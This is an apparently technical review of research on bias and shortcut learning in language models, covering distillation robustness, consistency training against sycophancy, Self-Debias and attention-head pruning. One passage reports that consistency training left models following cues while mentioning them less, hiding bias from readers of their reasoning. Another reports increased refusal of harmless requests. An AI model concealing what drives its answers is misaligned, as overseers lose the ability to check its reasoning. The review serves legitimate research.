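Distillation raised ordinary accuracy but barely changed out-of-distribution accuracy. Averaged over all models, students trained with a teacher differed from those trained without one by 1.4 points on ordinary data and 0.7 points on out-of-distribution data. On the text datasets, the out-of-distribution difference stayed within one point in either direction.

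For text, the gap was larger with distillation mainly because the distilled students did better on ordinary examples, while their accuracy on HANS and PAWS stayed about the same. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the smaller gap that models trained without distillation are less biased, which is too strong a claim for text. Someone choosing between the two text models would have little reason to prefer the one trained without a teacher.

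Among the image models, a tiny student with a base teacher was 7.5 points less accurate on its worst group than a tiny model trained without a teacher. With a large teacher, the gap was 1.9 points. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) found the same problem in other image classifiers, where a student of a debiased teacher did worse on its worst group than a student debiased without a teacher.

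An earlier experiment supports the result for text. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared two distilled versions of BERT with two undistilled models of the same size (66 million parameters).

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, the teacher | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 |
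| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| First six layers of BERT, no distillation | 80.8 | 51.6 |
| Six layers pretrained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The distilled models were more accurate on MNLI and no better on HANS. All four small models scored close to 50% on HANS, which is the score a model gets by answering "follows" to every question, so the test could hardly have shown any further harm from distillation.

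Cheng and colleagues studied only distillation that matches the teacher's outputs, and other kinds may do better. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) describes image experiments with artificial shortcuts in the training data. With simple distillation, accuracy on the test data fell almost to chance, while a more advanced method, SubDistill, kept it high.

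### Differences inside the networks

To find out where teacher and student part ways, Cheng and colleagues compared their internal activations layer by layer. They ran both models on the same examples and collected each layer's activations in a matrix with one row per example. With X from a teacher layer and Y from a student layer, and every column shifted to an average of zero, the standard similarity measure (linear centred kernel alignment) is

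CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

On ordinary examples, the student's early, middle and late layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers. On out-of-distribution examples, the early layers still matched, but the middle and late layers matched less well, which fits the drop in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues present this weaker match as evidence that the two models attend to different words, but the measure compares activations, not attention weights, so it does not test that directly.

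They also estimated how much each attention head and feed-forward layer pushes the model towards or away from an answer. Attention heads had a moderate positive effect in the teachers and a negative effect in the distilled students. The cause may be size rather than distillation, because attention heads also had a negative effect in small models trained without a teacher. The distilled students relied more on their feed-forward layers. If this holds generally, anyone pruning the neurons that carry a shortcut would have to find them again in the student.

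### Three proposed remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways of bringing the student closer to its teacher.

Data augmentation changes the training data for both teacher and student. The text data were generated examples, filtered to weaken the link between superficial features and labels, and the image data were sets in which every group was equally common. Iterative distillation moves down one size at a time, with a large model teaching a base model, which then teaches a medium one, and so on. The last remedy starts the student from the teacher's own weights, or from its first few layers if the teacher is larger.

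The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Distillation | Teacher and student: ordinary | Teacher and student: out-of-distribution | Teacher and student: reported gap | With and without distillation: out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| With data augmentation | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Iterative | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Student starts from teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 0.7 |

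The reported gaps do not match the accuracies. If a student loses 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 on out-of-distribution data, the gap between the two grows by 2.2. Even if the two differences always had opposite signs, they would add up to 12.4, not the reported 12.7. The accuracies are therefore safer to rely on. They show that augmentation brought students 1.9 points closer to their teachers on out-of-distribution data, iterative distillation 1.4 points, and using the teacher's weights 0.8 points.

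A student can move closer to its teacher without becoming more robust. With augmentation, the teacher also trained on the new data, and the gap between teacher and student would shrink if the teacher got worse. Augmentation also made students trained with and without a teacher almost identical, which suggests that their results came mostly from the data.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report the students' own accuracy, so their experiment is a better test of augmentation. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each training example, changing its style and sentence structure but not its label. They then distilled DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, into a smaller version of itself, and did the same with Qwen2.5. Their full method also gives each example a weight

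w = exp(−D / τ)

where D is the average disagreement between the teacher's predictions for the different versions of the example, and τ determines how sharply the weight falls. The student then copies the teacher less closely on examples where a change of wording changes the teacher's prediction.

| Student | Distillation | HANS (%) | SQuAD-v2 (F1) | NewsQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 71 million parameters | plain | 52.3 | 70.6 | 39.5 |
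| | with paraphrases | 61.0 | 51.5 | 54.4 |
| | with paraphrases and weights | 61.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 494 million parameters | plain | 51.7 | 75.5 | 16.4 |
| | with paraphrases | 52.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 |
| | with paraphrases and weights | 55.0 | 48.8 | 20.3 |

Paraphrases made a large difference to DeBERTa on HANS and a small one to Qwen2.5. The weights added 0.5 and 2.2 points, little more than the variation between seeds. For reading comprehension, the students trained on SQuAD-v2, with NewsQA as an out-of-distribution test. The paraphrases lowered scores on SQuAD-v2 itself by 19 to 27 points. Kannangara and Dutta think the paraphrases moved the training data too far from the original questions.

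The evidence for copying the teacher's weights is mixed. Du and colleagues made a model from the first six layers of BERT, and it kept none of BERT's advantage on HANS, but it was not distilled afterwards. For images, *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* reports that a student with a copy of the teacher's last layer nearly matched its teacher on the worst group. That method also gave some training examples more weight, so the copied layer may not explain the whole result.

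### From classifiers to chat models

The BERT and T5 models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and each learned one narrow task from a dataset that contains the shortcut. A chat model can answer the same questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, while GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, scored 91% and 82% when prompted. The comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of fine-tuning on MNLI.

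Larger models still use the shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 92% on MNLI. On HANS, they were right in 99% of the cases where the overlap rules work but only 42–43% of the cases where those rules fail. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that a few solved examples in the prompt were not enough to stop language models from using shortcuts, and suggests step-by-step reasoning instead.

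The results probably don't depend on the architecture of older models. In Kannangara and Dutta's experiment, plain distillation left both the DeBERTa and Qwen2.5 students at 52% on HANS, even though Qwen2.5 generates text one token at a time, like a chat model. With their full method, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 examples raised HANS accuracy from 52% to 68% for DeBERTa and from 53% to 66% for Qwen2.5.

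The results therefore apply most directly to a small model distilled for a single task, such as sorting documents or checking claims, on a limited set of labelled examples. A distilled chat model learns from far more varied text, often by imitating the teacher's whole answers. A rule like word overlap would probably predict the teacher's output much less often on such text, but none of these experiments distilled one chat model into another.

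## Training a model on its own unbiased answers, and tests on biases it never saw

A chat model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion often answers the same question correctly when the suggestion is absent. To reduce cue-induced biases like this one, a model can therefore be trained on its own answers to prompts without the cue. Chua and colleagues built their training method on this idea. Research in 2025 and 2026 repeated parts of their experiment on newer models, with mixed results. The approach needs more outside help for social bias, because the prompt often contains no cue to remove.

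### How the method works

Bias-augmented consistency training has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question from a clean prompt, which contains no cue, and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is (B)", and pick the suggested option at random.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its earlier answer, reasoning included, to the prompt with the cue.

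In an example from Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 generated reasoning from an unbiased prompt that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose option A. When the prompt was biased toward B, its reasoning was that the oil breaks down and adds nutrients. The training data pair the biased prompt with the reasoning for A.

Let x be the clean prompt, x̃ the prompt with the cue, and y an answer sampled from the original model given x. The loss for one training pair is

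L = −log q(y | x̃)

where q is the model in training. If p is the original model, the average of this loss over many sampled answers is

E[L] = H(p) + KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x̃) )

The entropy H(p) does not change during training, so minimising L also minimises the divergence between the two distributions. The method is therefore a form of self-distillation, in which the teacher is the original model with the clean prompt and the student is the same model with the cue. The student learns from sampled text instead of the teacher's full probabilities.

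The method needs no correct labels because the target is whatever the model would have answered without the cue. If that answer was wrong, the student learns to repeat the mistake. Training therefore makes answers depend less on the cue, but improves accuracy only where the cue was causing errors. Doing without labels is useful when biased reasoning is hard to spot. Chua and colleagues judged that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's answers to cued MMLU questions were biased but coherent enough to persuade a reader. Training reduced this to 15.1%.

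Choosing the suggested option at random also matters, because if the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whichever option the user names, and the cue would still influence its answer.

### Results on eight unseen cues

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 pairs, all with a suggested answer as the cue. They used GPT-4 to write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varied where it appeared in the prompt. To preserve the model's other abilities, they added 10,000 ordinary instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 itself. They trained the control model on the same kinds of data without the cues. All test questions came from datasets not used in training.

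The main measure is the biased reasoning rate:

BRR = P(suggested wrong option | cue) − P(same option | clean prompt)

GPT-3.5 chose the suggested wrong option 35.5% of the time with the cue and 12.5% without it. Its rate is the difference, 23 points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the rate is how often the answer changes. The BRR ratio is the rate after training divided by the rate before. A ratio of 1 means no improvement, and 0 means the cue no longer has any effect.

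| Cue | GPT-3.5 (%) | Control (%) | Consistency training (%) | BRR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Solved example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black square that marks the right option in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
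| Examples in which a bet's outcome matches whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The average rate for held-out cues fell by 16 points, of which the control accounts for 5. The other 11 points are evidence that learning to ignore one cue helped the model ignore others. Variety in the training data was important, since training with a single wording of the suggestion gave a held-out ratio of 0.80, much closer to the control's 0.88.

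Chua and colleagues offer explanations for the two weakest results. Most of the cues probably work by drawing the model towards an option, but an argument also supplies flawed steps that the model can copy. Option order adds no text that the model could learn to ignore. It also has no clean prompt, since a list of options always has some order, although the order-averaged teacher of Liusie and colleagues avoids this problem. Similarity to the training cue does not explain the other results well. An earlier answer planted in the conversation names an option, as the user's suggestion does, yet its ratio was 0.74, while the black squares make no claim about the answer and had a ratio of 0.41.

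The training also did not make the model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues rephrased each question in ten ways and measured how much the answers varied. The entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree, was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 bits for both the trained model and the control.

### What the training cost GPT-3.5

Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control. The score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed at about 8.4 out of 10.

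Accuracy did fall on a more targeted test, in which the right response looks like a mistake, such as copying a sentence word for word with its errors. It went from 52.4% to 45.0%, while the control scored 49.5%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model learned to disregard anything from the user that seems misleading, including genuine instructions.

Training on a smaller proportion of cued prompts seems to avoid this problem. When they made up only 2% of a set of 100,000 examples, accuracy on the same tasks was 49.9%, close to the control's. The ratio for held-out cues was still 0.66.

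### Matching activations instead of answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried matching the model's internal activations across prompts with and without the cue. In a preliminary test, they copied activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the prompt with the cue. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%.

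Activation consistency training tries to build this effect into the weights. Its loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(x̃; θ) − hₜ,ₗ(x; θ₀)‖²

where hₜ,ₗ is the vector for token t after layer l, θ stands for the weights in training, and θ₀ for the original weights. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that are the same in both versions, because training on all positions was unstable. The model never has to write an answer during this training.

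Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its MMLU accuracy without a suggestion. The last column shows results after ordinary fine-tuning on answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for Chua and colleagues' experiment.

| Model | Original | Answer consistency | Activation consistency | Answers from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
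| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

Both kinds of consistency training reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in the Gemma models. MMLU accuracy held steady or rose slightly in most cases. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost 1.2 points with answer consistency and 2.5 with activation consistency, and Gemma 2 2B, which lost 2.4 with activation consistency. MMLU is a lenient test here because it uses the same multiple-choice format as the training data.

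Irpan and colleagues call targets from an older model stale. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's answers lowered its MMLU accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. The size of the age gap may matter. A separate experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) used targets from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older. MMLU accuracy was 84.9% with those targets and 85.4% with the model's own answers, a difference within the margin of error. In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones before answer consistency training, and 73% after it.

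The sycophancy tests used new questions but the same kind of cue as the training, so they do not show whether the improvement carries over to other cues.

### Transfer in newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested cues that were not used in training. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist arguments for a wrong option. The average effect of five held-out cues fell for Llama. It did not fall for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because that model became more likely to stick to a wrong answer inserted as if it were its own.

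As another side effect of the training, the model mentioned the cue in fewer of the answers that the cue had changed. An answer written from the clean prompt never refers to a cue, so training on it makes the model less likely to mention one, even when the cue still influences the answer. Anyone checking the written reasoning for bias would find less evidence of it. The control model mentioned cues about as often as the original, so further training alone did not cause the drop.

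Imran and colleagues therefore proposed rate matching, which uses reinforcement learning instead of distillation. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Each answer to the cued prompt earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

where p is the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, p_ref is the share when it is absent, and T is 1 if this particular answer matches the cue and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the cue raises the share from 5% to 40%. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. The reward ignores the rest of the text, so the model remains free to mention the cue. Rate matching reduced the average effect of held-out cues in both models and mostly preserved mentions of the cue.

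Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on the same data. The fourth, attention consistency, matches how much each attention head attends to each part of the question. The training cue was again a suggested answer. They counted how often a cue made a model switch to the suggested wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without a cue.

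| Training | Gemma 2 2B: trained cue (%) | Gemma 2 2B: five held-out cues (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: trained cue (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: five held-out cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| Answer consistency | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| Activation consistency | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| Attention consistency | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

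Answer consistency, the method that had transferred in GPT-3.5, did not transfer on average in Llama, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Llama followed a planted earlier answer less often (58% instead of 75%) but followed an argument for a wrong option more often (74% instead of 51%). Gemma also followed such arguments more often, and they were among the biases to which the method had transferred least in GPT-3.5.

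It is unclear why Imran and colleagues saw transfer in the same Llama model. They trained on arguments instead of suggestions and had the model reason before answering, whereas Gupta, Zhang and Jin asked for a single letter. Chua and colleagues found slightly better transfer when the training answers included reasoning (a ratio of 0.62 against 0.70), but that difference is too small to explain the whole discrepancy.

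Some of the improvements in the table have other causes. On Gemma, the control without cues produced two thirds of the reduction that answer consistency did for the trained cue. After rate matching, Gemma answered D to 54% of clean questions, and a model that favours D is harder to push towards B. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin allowed for this preference, rate matching's advantage on held-out cues mostly disappeared for Gemma but remained clear for Llama.

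### Correct cues and cues in other places

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, and an ideal method would teach a model to resist only the wrong ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin took questions that a model got wrong without help and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. All four methods reduced how often the models followed each kind, and the two reductions differed by at most 7 percentage points. The pruning by Shapira and colleagues had a similar side effect.

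The training objectives explain this result, because a model can minimise each one by ignoring the cue altogether. Answer consistency trained the model to repeat the answer it gave without the suggestion, even when the suggestion was right. For Gemma, that answer differed from the correct suggestion on 144 of the 239 questions where the suggestion was right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin then used the correct labels to fix or remove wrong targets. After this change, the model kept more of its response to correct suggestions but resisted fewer wrong ones.

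The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. When a test cue came at the very end of the prompt, activation and attention consistency removed less than a tenth of its effect, and answer consistency made Llama follow it more than before. Placing the training cues at four different positions, as Chua and colleagues' data did, made answer consistency work on cues at the end too, but on Llama it halved the method's effect on cues at the start.

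Models that still followed a cue after training did so through the same attention heads as before. Gupta, Zhang and Jin took a few heads already known to carry cues to the answer and reset them to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had therefore weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it.

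### Correcting the student's own text

In answer consistency training, the student only practises on text that the teacher wrote from a clean prompt. It gets no practice at recovering once it has started to justify the user's suggestion. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the student write its own answer to the prompt with the cue. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the clean prompt and scores every token yₜ that the student wrote:

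δₜ = log q(yₜ | earlier tokens, x̃) − log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

A positive δₜ means the token was more likely with the cue than without it, and training makes such tokens less likely. The sum of the δₜ terms, averaged over the student's answers, is KL(student ‖ teacher), the reverse of the divergence in Chua and colleagues' method.

Across three models, the model gave the user's wrong answer on 15.4% of questions before training, 11.2% after answer consistency training and 8.1% after training with the new method. Answer consistency training also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, instruction following and mathematics by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

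These losses are far larger than those in GPT-3.5 or the Gemma models, so the harm from answer consistency training clearly depends on the model and the training recipe. Mathematics and science problems that need long reasoning may also reveal damage that MMLU misses. The sycophancy test again used the same kind of cue as the training, and the questions for both came from MMLU, so its results are not evidence of transfer to unseen biases.

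### Self-Debias and social bias

All these methods assume that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. Africa and Mani (2026, cited by Gupta, Zhang and Jin) found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. Social bias raises the same problem. In a BBQ question about whether an older or a younger person was forgetful, the stereotype comes from the model, and the question can't be asked without mentioning the two people's ages.

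*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with outside help and uses the model's own answers later. It trains Qwen3-8B in three stages.

The first stage uses about 10,000 BBQ questions with unbiased reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model learns to produce this reasoning both directly and after seeing a biased answer and an instruction to correct it.

The second stage trains the model to prefer an unbiased continuation y⁺ to a biased one y⁻ after the same opening. The preference for each example is

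r = β · log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. Only the text from the first biased step onwards counts, so the training does not penalise sound reasoning before it. A further term rewards equal progress across the B examples in a batch, using the index

J = (Σ r)² / (B · Σ r²)

J is 1 when all the values of r are equal. For two examples with values of 3 and 1, it is 16 / (2 × 10) = 0.8. This discourages the model from improving only on easy examples.

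In the third stage, the model generates its own training data from 5,000 unlabelled questions. The researchers force it to start with stereotyped reasoning and then revise its answer several times. They keep the last revision only if the answer has stopped changing, and pair it with the biased answer for further training. A stable answer can still be wrong, but by this stage the model has learned from GPT-4o's examples what an unbiased answer looks like. The original Qwen3-8B could not have supplied reliable revisions, since asking it to correct its answers lowered its average score from 77.5 to 64.0.

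The table shows scores without prompting for self-correction. Higher scores are better. Only BBQ was part of the first two stages. CEB is a collection of fairness tests, and the three parts shown here concern income, credit and toxic comments.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | After stage 1 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 95.2 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| UnQover (stereotypes in questions without enough information) | 97.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
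| CEB: income | 63.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| CEB: credit | 52.2 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| CEB: toxic comments | 72.4 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 68.8 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.7 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 |

The average over the five bias tests other than BBQ rose from 70.8 to 75.1. GPT-4o's reasoning added about 3 points in the first stage, and the self-generated data added about 1.4. More than half of the total gain came from the credit test.

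General ability did not fall on either test, but the 9-point rise on ARC-Challenge is hard to attribute to fairness. Learning from GPT-4o's explanations may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, which could also have raised some of the bias scores. A control trained on GPT-4o's reasoning about neutral questions would help separate the two effects, but the comparison has none.

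Feng and colleagues also report results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average rose from 52.3 to 81.4. Its averages after the first two stages and after the first round of the third match Qwen3-8B's to one decimal place, even though the original models were 25 points apart. Such close agreement is unlikely for two different models, so the Llama results are weak evidence that the method works beyond Qwen.

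## Experiments that switch off attention heads

Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that, after consistency training, cues still influenced the answer through the same few attention heads as before. This suggests a more direct repair by switching off the heads that carry a bias. It needs no teacher and usually no further training. Choosing the heads is difficult because models have from 72 (DistilGPT-2) to more than 5,000 (Llama-3.1-70B), and many are useful.

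### How a head gets a bias score

Each head in a layer produces a vector, and the layer joins these vectors and multiplies the result by a matrix W. To switch heads on and off, researchers multiply each head's vector by a mask value m:

layer output = [m₁ · head₁, m₂ · head₂, …, m_H · head_H] · W

With every m at 1, the model works as usual. Setting a head's m to 0 removes that head's contribution, and deleting the corresponding weights makes the change permanent. Some experiments instead replace a head's output with its average over many prompts. Others use patching, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different prompt. Patching needs a second run of the model, so it is a way to diagnose a bias rather than repair it.

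Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, used the mask to score all the heads of a model at once. Their measure of social bias was the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares the vectors that a model computes for words. For any word, let s be its average cosine similarity to female words minus its average similarity to male words. If X is a set of words stereotypically linked to women and Y a set linked to men, then

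|SEAT| = |mean of s over X − mean of s over Y| / standard deviation of s over both sets

The bias score of a head is the derivative of this quantity with respect to its mask value:

b = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

If b is positive, turning the head down slightly would reduce the measured bias, whereas a negative b means that the head counteracts the bias. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads, so the method takes little compute. However, the derivative describes a small change near m = 1, while pruning sets m to 0.

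Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' attention in pairs of sentences such as "women are emotional" and "men are emotional". In BERT's heads with positive scores, the stereotyped word attended more strongly to the group word in the stereotypical sentence. The other heads showed no significant difference.

### Early results in BERT

Of BERT-base's 144 attention heads, 45 had a positive score for gender bias. Yang and colleagues switched off different groups of heads and measured the model's SEAT scores and pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that fill in masked words.

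| Heads masked | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| The 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| The 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Masking the top three heads reduced bias by about 10%, while masking three random heads did not reduce it. The choice of heads therefore mattered, but most of the bias remained. Masking the other 42 heads with positive scores as well should have reduced it further, but this left SEAT at 1.21 and made the model much worse at predicting text.

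Yang and colleagues used SEAT both to choose the heads and to test the result, so they repeated the test with the log probability bias score, which Delobelle and Berendt also used. With 40 heads masked, the score for the stereotype linking men with science and women with the arts fell from 0.97 to 0.33, but the score for the stereotype about careers and family only fell from 1.39 to 1.31. With all 45 masked, the careers and family score rose to 1.57. The fewest heads masked in this second test was ten, so it does not confirm the benefit of masking only three.

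Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, used training to choose which parts of BERT's attention heads to prune. They froze BERT's weights and attached a trainable score to each block of weights in the heads. A block stayed in the model only if its score was above a threshold. One term of the training objective pushed the vectors of words like "nurse" to be perpendicular to those of words like "woman", and a second term discouraged other changes.

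The less biased models also did worse on language tasks. The original BERT had a StereoSet stereotype score of 0.63, where 0.5 is neutral, and an average of 79.3 on GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks. Pruning small blocks brought the stereotype score to between 0.49 and 0.56 but lowered the GLUE average to between 62 and 68. Many of these models scored close to zero on CoLA, the grammar test in GLUE. Pruning whole heads lowered the GLUE average less, to between 71 and 74, but only reduced the stereotype score to between 0.56 and 0.59.

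When the procedure could prune small blocks, it completely removed at most eight heads. Joniak and Aizawa took this as a sign that many heads share the bias. This evidence is indirect, because the objective did not favor pruning blocks from the same head. Their results from pruning whole heads are stronger evidence, since some of the bias remained after the procedure removed 58 to 93 of the 144 heads.

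Pruning itself probably caused much of the performance loss that Joniak and Aizawa describe as a general trade-off between bias and performance. When they fine-tuned some of BERT's early middle layers on the same objective without pruning, the stereotype score fell to 0.54 and the GLUE average was 74.7. Pruned models with similar stereotype scores averaged about 65 on GLUE. The study did not include a random-pruning control, which would have helped to separate the effect of pruning from that of debiasing.

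*Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023), a study from Dartmouth College, traced stereotypes mainly to a small subset of attention heads and reported that pruning those heads did little harm to language ability.

### Protecting the heads that language depends on

A head with a high bias score may also be important for predicting text. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, therefore gave each head two scores. They had models continue prompts such as "Hi, I'm a gay father" and used a classifier to rate how toxic each continuation was. Bias is the sum, over all groups g, of the distance between the toxicity T_g for that group and the average over groups:

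bias = Σ_g |T_g − T̄|

If the average toxicity is 0.6 for one group and 0.8 for another, the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The two scores of a head h come from removing it and measuring again:

z_bias(h) = bias with h − bias without h

z_ppl(h) = perplexity with h − perplexity without h

The method first protects a share γ of the heads, choosing those whose removal raises perplexity most. It then prunes the remaining heads with the highest z_bias. For example, GPT-2 has 144 heads, so with γ = 0.3 the method protects 43 of them. Pruning 20% of the total removes about 29 of the other 101.

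Pruning attention heads by their bias score, while keeping the heads most important to language modeling, reduced gender bias in all six models tested, by 8% (Llama 2) to 39.5% (the smallest GPT-Neo). Pruning by the bias score alone usually reduced bias more but often raised perplexity to unacceptable levels.

Zayed and colleagues also tested whether pruning heads chosen for their effect on gender bias changes other biases. In three small models, it reduced biases about race, nationality and sexual orientation. Religious bias fell in two of the models but rose slightly in DistilGPT-2, where the heads that increased gender bias tended to reduce religious bias.

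### Why sets of heads need a search

Zayed and colleagues scored heads one at a time, and they acknowledge that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their individual effects. Later heads use the output of earlier heads as part of their input, so the effect of removing one head depends on which others remain.

Scoring attention heads by removing them one at a time can understate or overstate their combined effect on bias. If heads A and B both carry a person's gender to the position where the model writes an occupation, removing either one changes nothing because the other still carries it. Both heads score zero, even though removing both would eliminate the bias. If B instead only passes on what it receives from A, removing either might lower the bias by 0.1, and removing both would also lower it by 0.1, not by the 0.2 that the two scores add up to.

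The best set to prune may differ from the set of heads with the best individual scores, but testing every set is infeasible. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, and measuring the bias and perplexity of a single set takes about 13 minutes. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) made the search feasible with surrogates, small neural networks that predict these measurements. They pruned about 27,500 random sets of heads from Llama-2-7B, measured the results, and trained one surrogate to predict bias and another to predict perplexity. A prediction takes about a third of a millisecond.

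The search itself uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random set of heads to prune and repeatedly adds or drops one head. The cost of a set is

cost = ε · predicted bias + (1 − ε) · predicted perplexity

with both predictions scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The search always accepts a change that lowers the cost or leaves it the same. It accepts one that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−Δ / T), where the temperature T falls over time. For Δ = 0.02, this probability is 67% at T = 0.05 and 2% at T = 0.005. Early on, the search can therefore leave a set that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

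Using surrogates instead of running the language model each time, a three-hour search can cover about 32 million sets of heads in Llama-2-7B rather than 14. However, collecting the training data and training the surrogates took about 1,900 GPU hours.

Dasu and colleagues then pruned the chosen heads and measured the gender bias and perplexity of the real models. Each cell in the table gives the two values in that order. The last column shows the lowest bias they found by pruning up to 20% of heads at random.

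| Model | Unpruned | Zayed and colleagues' method | Attention Pruning | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.43 / 65.3 | 0.31 / 78.2 | 0.29 / 74.9 | 0.33 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.40 / 43.6 | 0.27 / 58.1 | 0.26 / 52.1 | 0.29 / 56.3 |
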